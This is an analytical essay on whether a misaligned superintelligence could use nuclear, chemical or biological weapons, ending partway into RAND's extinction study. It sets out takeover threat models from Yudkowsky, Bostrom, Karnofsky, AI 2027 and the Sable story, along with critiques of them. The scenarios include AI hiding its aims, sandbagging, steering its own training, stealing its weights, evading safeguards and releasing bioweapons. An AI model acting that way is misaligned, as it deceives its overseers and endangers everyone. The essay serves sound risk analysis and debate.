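# Could a misaligned superintelligence use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons? The scenarios, the evidence and the dispute over their weight

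## What the scenario claims, and the terms it uses

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe a catastrophe in which an AI system gains the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and large numbers of people die or lose control of their future. The system they imagine is far more capable than any human, is connected to the world's computer networks and pursues aims that nobody gave it. No such system exists today. The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all wrote about machines escaping human control, and recent progress in AI has revived the subject.

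The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research for policymakers, classes such events as "loss of control", meaning scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different things.

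### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, uses much the same wording in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against a rush to build one. In the 1960s, Good wrote of a similar idea, an "ultraintelligent machine". Researchers disagree about how close anyone is to building one. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the MIT researcher Max Tegmark argues that superintelligence is near, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

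The definition concerns cognitive ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. On that reading, a superintelligence is by definition very good at planning, but it does not necessarily have a laboratory, a budget or a body. One of the main questions about the scenario is whether good plans are enough to get those things.

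In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their proposed US law, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's definition also mentions humanity's destruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Legislators have an obvious reason to define superintelligence by the danger they want to prevent, but such definitions partly assume the answer to the question of whether a superintelligence could destroy humanity.

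The other use is much looser. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. These include existing software such as chatbots on government websites. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that this use is likely to be confused with the researchers' term.

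### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. An "aim" here is an outcome the system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system is conscious or has feelings. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions of misalignment and finds that some authors apply "misaligned" to an AI's goals, some to its behaviour and some to both.

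Misalignment can arise without malice. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn the wrong goal from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. After the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept heading for that spot.

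These examples are a long way from mass killing. Thorstad points out that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. The weapons scenario requires an AI that gives human disempowerment much too little weight, or that values some other goal so highly that the loss to humanity hardly counts against it. Bostrom argues that high intelligence would not rule this out. According to his "orthogonality thesis", more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He adds that the thesis leaves open how hard a given goal would be to build in. Because the thesis concerns only what is possible, it is a reason not to assume that a superintelligence must be benevolent, but it does not show that one is likely to be dangerous.

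### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation for why an AI with an odd goal would want weapons is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, such as survival and resources. Stephen Omohundro published early versions of the idea in 2008. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

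The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the everyday example: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a robot that places no value on its own existence has a reason to avoid being switched off before it delivers the coffee. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that this reason lapses once the coffee arrives. Worries about power-seeking therefore concern aims of much broader scope, for which survival and resources stay useful for a long time and on a large scale.

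An AI with a broad aim has reason to keep running and to gather resources. People might switch it off or want the resources themselves, so taking away their ability to interfere would serve its aim, and weapons are one way to do that. The AI need not hate humans for this argument to hold. But humans matter in it only as an obstacle, and an agent can deal with obstacles by concealment, bargaining or persuasion as well as by force. A reader who accepts every step therefore has a reason to think an AI would want humans out of the way, but still needs a further reason to think it would choose a weapon.

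Thorstad argues that the argument fails at an earlier step. He separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation combines: that power would help with many goals, and that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad examines the informal arguments for this claim and a mathematical one by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who treat power as the ability to reach valuable future states and try to show that most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. He concludes that neither kind of argument establishes the stronger claim.

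*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that these scenarios tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal, whereas humans have no such goal and the language models behind today's chatbots succeed because they adapt to different contexts.

I think these objections seriously weaken the claim that we should expect dangerous power-seeking from advanced AI by default. They are less effective against the claim that it is possible, since the scenario needs only one sufficiently capable system that lacks the usual scruples. Some of Thorstad's evidence is also thin. He asked the model GPT-4o whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is much weaker evidence of how an AI agent with real tools and a long task would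 act.

### Two meanings of "misuse"

"AI misuse of weapons" can mean that an AI uses weapons for its own ends, or that people use an AI to help them get weapons. Here, "human misuse" means only the second. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, groups both under dangerous capabilities, a category in which mass harm may come from malicious people, misaligned AI or a system failure.

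Human misuse of AI and an attack by a misaligned AI need different evidence. In human misuse, a person has the motive and does the physical work, and the AI contributes knowledge. Researchers can measure that contribution as uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI than without it. A misaligned AI would need its own motive and some way to get the physical work done. A large uplift result is therefore evidence about an AI's knowledge, but it provides very little evidence about whether an AI would ever start an attack.

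The two sometimes overlap. Someone might deliberately instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as one route to loss of control. An AI might also find willing helpers among people who already want weapons.

### Five conditions

For the scenario to happen as described, five things have to be true:

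1. The AI has the ability to plan and direct an attack with such weapons.
2. It has an aim that the harm would serve.
3. It gains access to physical means, through networks, machines or people.
4. The attack succeeds in spite of what people do to stop it or to limit the damage.
5. The AI can keep running afterwards.

The first three follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fairly closely, in which loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the AI access and opportunity. The last two matter more for weapons than for loss of control in general. RAND, an American research organisation, works with a similar list of four requirements for extinction.

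If each of the five conditions has a 50% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. At 90% each, it is 59%. So people who differ fairly modestly on each condition can reach very different final estimates. People also easily forget that the conditions are not independent. An AI with enough ability would probably find access easier to get and human countermeasures easier to beat. Anyone who estimates the five separately, with today's systems in mind, and then multiplies them will get too low a number for a superintelligence.

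An AI whose aim ended with the attack would not need to meet the fifth condition, because it would have no need to survive. But instrumental convergence explains the attack as a means to long-term aims, and an AI with such aims needs electricity, working hardware and someone or something to repair it. An attack that killed the people who run the power stations could defeat its own purpose. The fifth condition therefore also bears on the second, because an AI that cannot yet do without people has a reason not to kill them.

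### What a global connection adds

The scenario relies largely on the assumption that the AI is connected to everything. It could then act on computers in many countries at once and copy itself to other machines. Bostrom notes that software agents can create exact duplicates of themselves, so the survival of any particular copy may matter little to them. Switching off one machine might then achieve nothing. An AI with permission to open accounts and make payments could also hold and spend money. It would be in contact with very large numbers of people, some of whom it might persuade, pay or deceive.

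These advantages depend on what people have allowed an AI to access and do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the danger: how critical the systems it interacts with are, what channels it has for affecting the world, and what it is authorised to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing are both online, but only the agent has an obvious opportunity to copy itself. Even so, the report judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks involved in renting computing power.

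An internet connection does not give a superintelligence hands, a laboratory or the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes equipment, controlled materials and difficult procedures. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. AI agents can already operate some laboratory equipment, which reduces the obstacle, but someone still has to own and stock the laboratory. Nuclear weapons already exist, but an outsider who wanted to launch one would have to get past nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on, authorises and prevents their use). An internet connection would not make a superintelligence part of that system, and at most would let it influence the people who are, for instance through false information.

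### How far each weapon reaches

Chemical weapons harm the people the substance reaches. The harm can be terrible, but it is local. The substance does not multiply, so an attacker needs more of it in more places to harm more people.

A contagious disease can keep spreading after its release because each infected person may infect others. The eventual harm may therefore not be proportional to the size of the original release, and the disease can cross borders without further effort by the attacker. This is why biological weapons get most of the attention in discussions of extinction. But not all biological weapons are contagious, and the spread of those that are depends on immunity, behaviour and public health measures, which an attacker cannot fully control.

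Nuclear weapons lie somewhere in between. They would cause enormous immediate destruction, but the arsenals are finite and nine states hold all of them. A nuclear war could also harm countries that nobody attacked, through nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities might cause. An AI would not need to build the weapons itself, but it would have difficulty using them because their owners guard every one.

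### Catastrophe, disempowerment and extinction

Writers on AI risk often switch between three outcomes without saying so. A global catastrophe is worldwide harm short of extinction, though studies differ on how much harm qualifies. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, whether or not people die. Extinction is the death of every human, or of so many that the species cannot recover. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists disempowerment and extinction as separate concerns. Philosophers often use "existential catastrophe" for extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's prospects. Thorstad notes that one can reject the premise that disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe.

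The three outcomes differ greatly in what a weapon would have to do. Extinction requires that almost nobody survives anywhere, including on remote islands and in places with good warning and large stores of food. A global catastrophe requires much less, and several historical events come close or qualify, depending on the threshold. To disempower humanity, an AI might only have to threaten to use a weapon, or use it once, and it might not need one at all.

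So an argument about one outcome often doesn't settle the others. Evidence that extinction by disease is extremely difficult is reassuring about extinction, but it may have no bearing on the risk of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Similarly, a good case that a superintelligence could take control doesn't show that it would have any reason to kill everyone, or that it could do so with any of these three types of weapon.

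## Written scenarios in which a superintelligence turns to weapons

A few writers have described step by step how a superintelligence might defeat humanity, and most later discussion refers back to their stories. They usually offer these stories as illustrations, not predictions. Readers can still use the details to check which of the five conditions a writer has argued for and which the writer has only assumed. Before 2025, the decisive technology was usually self-replicating nanotechnology, which does not exist. In the two best-known scenarios of 2025, the superintelligence relies heavily on a biological weapon.

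### Nanotechnology and the hidden plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set the pattern for many of the later stories. In a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person but starts with no direct means of acting on the physical world. It gets commercial laboratories and an unsuspecting human helper to make crude molecular machinery that can build better machinery. After a few rounds, the AI has what Yudkowsky calls "rapid infrastructure", the means to change the outside world on a large scale at its own speed. He guesses that this might take a week, which at a millionfold speed-up would give the AI more than 19,000 years to think.

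The AI in this story may want almost anything, and Yudkowsky argues that it could use people's atoms for something else. The later forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that living things hold a great deal of energy, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to leave alone. An AI this powerful hardly needs weapons. Yudkowsky writes that it would not bother with robot armies or blackmail, and that people would die because it rebuilt the world around them.

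Yudkowsky argues at length for the first two of the five conditions, ability and a harmful aim. The other three depend on nanotechnology, which lets the AI act physically, makes its attack too fast for anyone to counter, and replaces the workers it would otherwise need afterwards. If such machines are impossible, or take decades to develop, the story no longer supports any of these three conditions.

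He wrote that he was not smart enough to know the real route, and that a superintelligence would combine small capabilities the way a hacker combines minor flaws to take over a computer, trying another path whenever one was blocked. He granted the AI almost unlimited power as a conservative assumption for designers. If an AI would hurt people once it had magic powers, he argued, something is wrong with its design, whether or not it ever gets them. This is good engineering practice, just as a bridge builder allows for a heavier lorry than will probably ever cross. But a safety margin does not predict the actual load, so this argument does not support reading the chapter as a forecast.

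Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the story into a general pattern. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the phases of this pattern. Researchers build a "seed AI" that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work, and an intelligence explosion then makes it superintelligent. During "covert preparation", it draws up a long-term plan, hides its aims so that the programmers do not shut it down, and escapes their control if necessary. Once it is strong enough, it pursues its aims openly.

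Covert preparation has probably influenced the later debate most. It gives a misaligned AI a reason to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour in tests cannot settle what the AI would do later. But an aligned AI would behave well too, so supporters of the hypothesis that an AI is secretly preparing cannot count good behaviour as evidence for it. The hypothesis fits any record of good behaviour unless researchers can look inside the system or catch it when it has no idea that anyone is watching.

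IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* takes the idea further, arguing that a digital system can be patient because it does not age. But each extra year would give its developers another chance to notice something, retrain the system or replace it, and would give other people time to build rivals. People would also have much more time to prepare than they would against an AI that wins in a week.

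One of Bostrom's illustrations of the open phase has nanofactories making poison gas, and he adds that an AI might instead manipulate politics and markets, or hack existing weapons. But his argument does not depend on any of these. He thinks we can predict the outcome without knowing the means, but only on the large assumptions that the AI has no intellectual peers and that nobody has arranged effective safety measures in advance. His idea of a cognitive "superpower" also assumes a good deal, since a skill counts as one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with several superpowers would beat its opponents almost by definition, which is the only reason the fourth condition needs no separate argument.

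These scenarios depend on whether an AI could get far ahead of everyone else. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's suggestion that a machine able to make itself smarter would keep finding further improvements and leave humans far behind. The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky online in 2008. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that borrow from one another, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier of AI so far, which fits Hanson's view. But no AI has yet taken over most of the work of improving itself, which is when Yudkowsky expected the gap to open.

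Yudkowsky returned to this scenario in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a post he introduced as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He kept the outline, in which an AI with internet access uses commercial laboratories and an unwitting helper to build nanotechnology. This time he calls it a lower bound, because a real superintelligence would find something at least as good, and he has everyone die at practically the same moment, so that nobody can respond. Most of the post is about why alignment is hard, so it adds much more about the AI's aims than about how an attack would work.

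In the *Transcript* of a Q&A with Yudkowsky after his appearance on the podcast Bankless, a listener asked how the AI could have no need of humans when, even in the doomsday story, it relied on them to make its virus. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, the AI needs people for only one or two steps, which partly answers the question. But this works only if those steps lead to machinery that can replace human labour, because an AI that gained only a weapon would still need people.

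### How far the nanotechnology matters

*For FAI*, a post from the online community where these stories circulate, complains that their writers have "swept under the rug" the physics of nanotechnology. Phrases such as "cracks protein folding" make a long series of unsolved problems sound like one puzzle that a clever enough mind would solve quickly.

The history of protein folding supports both sides. Some critics argued that computing how proteins fold would take an absurd amount of calculation, because they assumed it meant simulating every force on every atom. They underestimated how well a shortcut could work. By 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of many proteins by learning from known examples. But Yudkowsky's one-week timeline began when a fast AI first became able to solve protein folding, and AlphaFold brought nobody noticeably closer to self-replicating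 machines. Designing a device that works, copies itself and survives outside a laboratory requires much more than predicting the shape of a protein.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without nanotechnology or superintelligence. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He supposes that the systems are only about as capable as humans. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same machines to run many copies, by his estimate several hundred million for about a year each. These copies could earn money, do research, break into computers, recruit human allies and eventually establish themselves somewhere out of human reach.

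This is a better argument for the ability condition than a story about one genius, because human organisations already show what large numbers of ordinary people can do. His figure depends on a rough guess about how much computing power the training would take, but the argument would still hold if he were wrong by a factor of ten. It depends more on the copies cooperating with each other against people. Human groups of that size contain informers and defectors. Copies of one model might be more united, or they might all share any scruples their developers managed to train into them.

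More minds also don't speed up everything. If an experiment depends on living cells that take a month to grow, a hundred million researchers will still have to wait a month for the result. They can run other experiments at the same time, but only if they have the laboratories. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for plans that depend on thinking, software and persuasion, and weaker for a weapon that somebody has to develop and test.

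### A biological weapon as the last step

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts the weapon at the end of the story. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research while competing with a Chinese rival. The scenario has two endings. Kokotajlo (2025) explains in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the "race" ending OpenBrain doesn't slow down, because its staff wrongly think they have solved the alignment problem.

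The resulting AIs want to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, because these drives helped them succeed in training. They gain access to the physical world mainly because people grant it. The company and the government trust them, and fear of falling behind leads both to hand over more and more of the economy and the armed forces. The AIs get large numbers of factories and robots. The American and Chinese systems strike a deal with each other and present their joint successor, Consensus-1, as a guarantee of peace. The AI does not release biological weapons until 2030, when the robot economy can do without people and people have started to get in its way. Drones then hunt down the survivors.

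This order of events makes *AI 2027* stronger than the older stories in two respects. The AI needs no ingenious trick to gain access, because companies and governments have ordinary commercial and military reasons to grant it. The AI also waits to attack until it can maintain itself, so *AI 2027* explains how the fifth condition is met. The scenario is weaker on the speed of development, which rests on a forecast of how quickly AI can automate AI research, and on the attack, which it assumes will succeed.

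The weapon also matters less than it first appears, because the scenario is mainly about disempowerment, and extinction comes only at the end. By 2030 humanity has already lost control of its future. If the attack failed, many more people would survive, but they would still live in a world run by the AI.

### A pandemic that makes people dependent

The Sable story appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published in September 2025. Sable is an AI that a fictional company, Galvanic, has just finished training. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video version of the story, collects passages on how Sable works. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to solve mathematical problems, and the processors act as one mind with shared memories.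 Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. If each string counted as one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

During the run, Sable's thinking drifts so far from the form its developers know that a safeguard fails to trigger. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. It also shapes its answers so that the next round of training will preserve what it wants to keep.

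*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review in the legal and security publication Lawfare, outlines the scenario roughly as follows. An AI called Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

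Sable's final aims are strange by-products of its training and don't include people. Yet it avoids killing everyone at first, because its data centres would stop working without people to maintain them. Instead, the disease makes humanity dependent on Sable. Survivors need treatments, so they give Sable huge amounts of computing power for medical research, and they let AI replace the missing workers. Humans die out later, when Sable no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore do take the fifth condition seriously, but this makes their plot much more complicated. The pandemic has to be severe enough to make people desperate but not so severe that the power goes out, and nobody must suspect who caused it.

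Most of the book argues for the second condition, on the grounds that training can leave a system with aims as far from its developers' target as a taste for ice cream is from evolution's "aim" of reproduction. The book partly assumes the first condition. Sable's shared mind, private language and long-term memory all arrive in a single model, so it goes from harmless to dangerous within one night. AI in Context dropped several of these features to make Sable more like a scaled-up version of current models. In the video, Sable runs as many separate copies and reasons in text. The story therefore depends less on new inventions, but that isn't evidence that its events would happen.

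*AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, a university review from Ethics Unwrapped, says the work it reviews often falls back on parables and science fiction. It concedes that there is little alternative, since nobody can describe in advance how a superintelligence would work.

### Losing to a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't depend on the details of the Sable scenario, which some readers may find far-fetched. An ordinary player can be almost certain of losing to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without being able to predict any of its moves, since predicting them would require playing as well as the program. They argue that people can likewise expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence without knowing how. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, makes a similar point about weapons, saying that whatever method a superintelligence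 chose would probably be better than any plan people can come up with now.

The argument is right that refuting one plan, such as Sable's pandemic, does not refute the general claim, because a capable opponent whose plan fails will look for another. People also often predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A small company, for example, can expect to lose a lawsuit against a much better legal team without foreseeing the arguments.

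Chess players know from experience how confident to be about who will win. The Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% of the available points, and one rated 800 points higher should score 99%. These figures are meaningful because people have recorded the results of enormous numbers of games played under the same rules. No such records exist for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, so there is no rating gap to put into the formula.

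Chess suits a fast thinker unusually well because the rules are fixed and both players can see the entire board, so a player needs no further information to find the best move. A weapons programme needs some facts that are not in any book or database and can only be found by experiments, which take time and equipment and can fail. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn far more from existing data, rely on advanced simulations, build in wide margins for error and use its first experiments to speed up the next ones. That is a plausible reason to expect fewer experiments, but it doesn't show how many would still be needed.

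The starting position matters too. In chess both sides begin with equal forces, but a new AI begins with no territory, army or hands, and runs on machines its opponents own. Skill can make up for a large disadvantage, but even the best chess player cannot win with only a king. In *AI 2027*, people give the AI the resources it lacks before the conflict starts, while in the 2008 scenario it has to create its own.

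Some of the differences favour the AI. The real world has no fixed rules, so an attacker could make moves the defenders do not know exist, and people might not notice that a conflict had begun. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would certainly lose, because two centuries of industry have given the modern army better weapons, though its soldiers are no more intelligent than the cavalrymen. The comparison supports the claim that a large technological lead is decisive, but it does not show how quickly intelligence alone could produce one.

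At best, the chess argument supports the fourth condition, once we assume that the AI wants a conflict and has the means to fight one. The more strongly someone believes that a superintelligence would use a method nobody can foresee, the less reason they have to expect it to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which everybody already knows about. We can use evidence about those weapons to judge how dangerous the foreseeable routes are, but not to rule out an unforeseen one.

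### Is intelligence power?

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, finds this kind of argument irritating. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a commentary from September 2026, he compares it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. He lists five scenarios: "we'll never know", paperclips, bioweapons, nuclear war and humans destroying their own society. He says the order runs roughly from vague to precise and from least to most probable. If "we'll never know" means only that some method will work, it cannot be less probable than the specific methods it includes. His ranking makes sense only if that item means a method beyond human imagination, which is narrower than the claim in the chess argument.

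Walsh's main objection is to the paperclip scenario, Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI built to make paperclips turns the whole planet into them. He says it confuses intelligence with power. Paperclip factories would need planning permission, the public would protest, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. He argues that many such obstacles stop even very intelligent people from getting their way.

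In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) had already answered people who call intelligence no match for guns or money. He wrote that they talk as if guns had grown on trees and mice used money. The word "intelligence" makes us think of a clever professor, he argued, and clever professors are not especially powerful, but the skills that make politicians and business leaders powerful are also in the brain. Humans beat lions by changing what the contest was about, not by growing bigger claws.

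Yudkowsky's reply rebuts the general claim that intelligence and power are different things, because human intelligence did become power in the long run. But that took a very long time and billions of people with hands who passed on what they learned. A single human with a modern brain, alone among lions 50,000 years ago, would have been in serious trouble. So this history is much weaker evidence about a single new system on somebody else's computers than about a population that has had time to build.

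Humans' superior intelligence has not given us control over every less intelligent species. A reader commenting on The Argument's review of the book points to the mosquito that carries malaria, which humans would benefit greatly from eradicating but are nowhere near eradicating. This is a good reason to doubt that superior intelligence would be enough to cause human extinction. It is less reassuring about human disempowerment, because mosquitoes have little control over how humans run the world.

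Walsh's examples of friction also assume that the AI submits its plans and waits for approval. A covert AI would do neither, and in *AI 2027* the government itself wants the factories. Physical obstacles, such as the need for materials and equipment, are harder to avoid. I find Kraus's version of the objection more convincing than Walsh's because he applies it to particular steps. Each obstacle that Sable gets past is also a point where people could stop it. Companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could monitor the memories and messages of more capable ones. Yudkowsky would answer that a superintelligence takes another path when one is blocked. But each blocked path delays it and gives people another chance to catch it, so the number of barriers still matters.

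### Would the defenders have advanced technology too?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised what may be the best objection to the race ending of *AI 2027*. He accepted most of the story for the sake of argument but disputed the final step. In the scenario, technology is advancing so fast by 2030 that nanobots are on the horizon, and Buterin argued that defenders would benefit from this progress too. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by then, he reasoned, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He also expected people to have wearable devices that protect them from infections. He therefore considered a clean annihilation unlikely, though he did not expect a clean victory for humanity either and thought a biological war between AIs would still be extremely dangerous.

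Kokotajlo conceded part of this, agreeing that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could put the defences in place quickly enough. He also said real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story simple. He could imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive strike.

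Kokotajlo did not accept that there would be a friendly AI to organise the defence. In the race ending, the most capable AIs are all misaligned and have already used their lead to absorb or undermine their competitors. They would also develop the protective technology, and could quietly do it badly. Even if some company had an aligned AI, Kokotajlo feared that being six months behind would be enough to lose, and he expected the extra work of alignment to delay a careful company by more than three months.

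Tom Davidson, another researcher, raised two objections in the comments. He argued that building physical infrastructure takes years, so a defender who is six months behind might still be in time. He also argued that AIs sabotaging defensive research would risk detection. A company could ask both its AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defences, and get suspicious if the AI had missed the best ideas. It might then train the misalignment away. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI doesn't do most of what outside experts would recommend to prevent a concentration of power, yet this convinces nobody that the company is evil, because people disagree about what it should be doing. He thought OpenBrain's employees would be just as unable to agree on whether their AI was sabotaging them or merely had different priorities.

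That comparison is not entirely fair, because the public cannot open up OpenAI and retrain it, whereas a company has a great deal of control over its own model if its staff are suspicious enough to use it. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point in the same discussion. He compared OpenBrain's position to that of the US government and civil society combined, and thought their joint pressure would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo granted that a company united in distrust of its AI would be in a different situation, but he was picturing one whose leaders trust the AI while a few junior employees worry.

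Several misaligned AIs might not keep each other in check. Finnveden thought they would have the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that one AI might do better by siding with humans against the others. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans could not enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine.

Yudkowsky questioned whether people build defences in time even when they can. He pointed out that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, and that the Covid-19 pandemic had not ended risky virus research. These examples count against the assumption that useful defences appear automatically, but they don't show that people could not build them. Buterin and Kokotajlo have fairly similar views on defence. Buterin prefers defences that make potential victims harder to hurt to ones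 that hunt down attackers. Kokotajlo agrees where this is feasible, but notes that we deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. Both also think there would be more room for defence if superintelligence arrived later. They disagree mainly about who will control the best AI when the attack comes.

### What happens before superintelligence

Kraus thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. His doubts that the AI would succeed overlap with Walsh's and Buterin's. Billions of capable AI agents may exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and some might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on our side, so they might collude and leave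 humans out. Whether a misaligned AI would succeed therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small errors can be fatal and engineers may get no chance to fix them. Kraus objects that analogies are easy to find. He says one could equally argue that nuclear weapons descend from explosives, which people built to kill, while the ancestors of a superintelligence are mostly harmless chat assistants. He also finds the comparison with evolution misleading, because evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and change course. He is optimistic mainly because AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not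 tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus grants that this might be true of a complete solution, but he sees no good reason to rule out systems that are capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

The world around Sable is the least believable part of the story. Sable can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, yet Galvanic does no real safety testing and hundreds of companies adopt the model with as little scrutiny. There are no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies notice Sable's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic even today, and much more so in a future where people are used to powerful AI. Job losses, scams or an attempted attack could alarm the public and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that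 "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", which is often true, but they would need to show that it holds for every shock along the way.

This reflects a disagreement about how suddenly the danger arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish systems weak enough to study safely from the first system that could kill everyone. They argue that safety methods that worked on the weaker systems may fail on that one, just as tests on Earth cannot guarantee that a spacecraft will survive near Mars. They may have in mind something like the jump from chimpanzee to human intelligence. If AI abilities jump like that, the first serious takeover attempt could come from a system able to succeed. If they grow in smaller steps, some earlier system will probably try and fail, and its developers will have a real case to learn from.

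## Studies of whether an AI could cause extinction with these weapons

Most of these scenarios assume that the attack works. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND tested that assumption by trying to work out how an AI could kill every human, and published the results in May 2025 in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, a physical scientist, also described the work for general readers in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

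### What the RAND team tested

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe them out with any tools it might have. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so they set their scepticism aside and looked for one.

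The study examined whether an AI could cause human extinction with these weapons if it tried, and left open whether it would ever try. This avoids most of the arguments about misalignment and instrumental convergence. It also means the study cannot give a probability of extinction, which would depend on the AI's aims as well.

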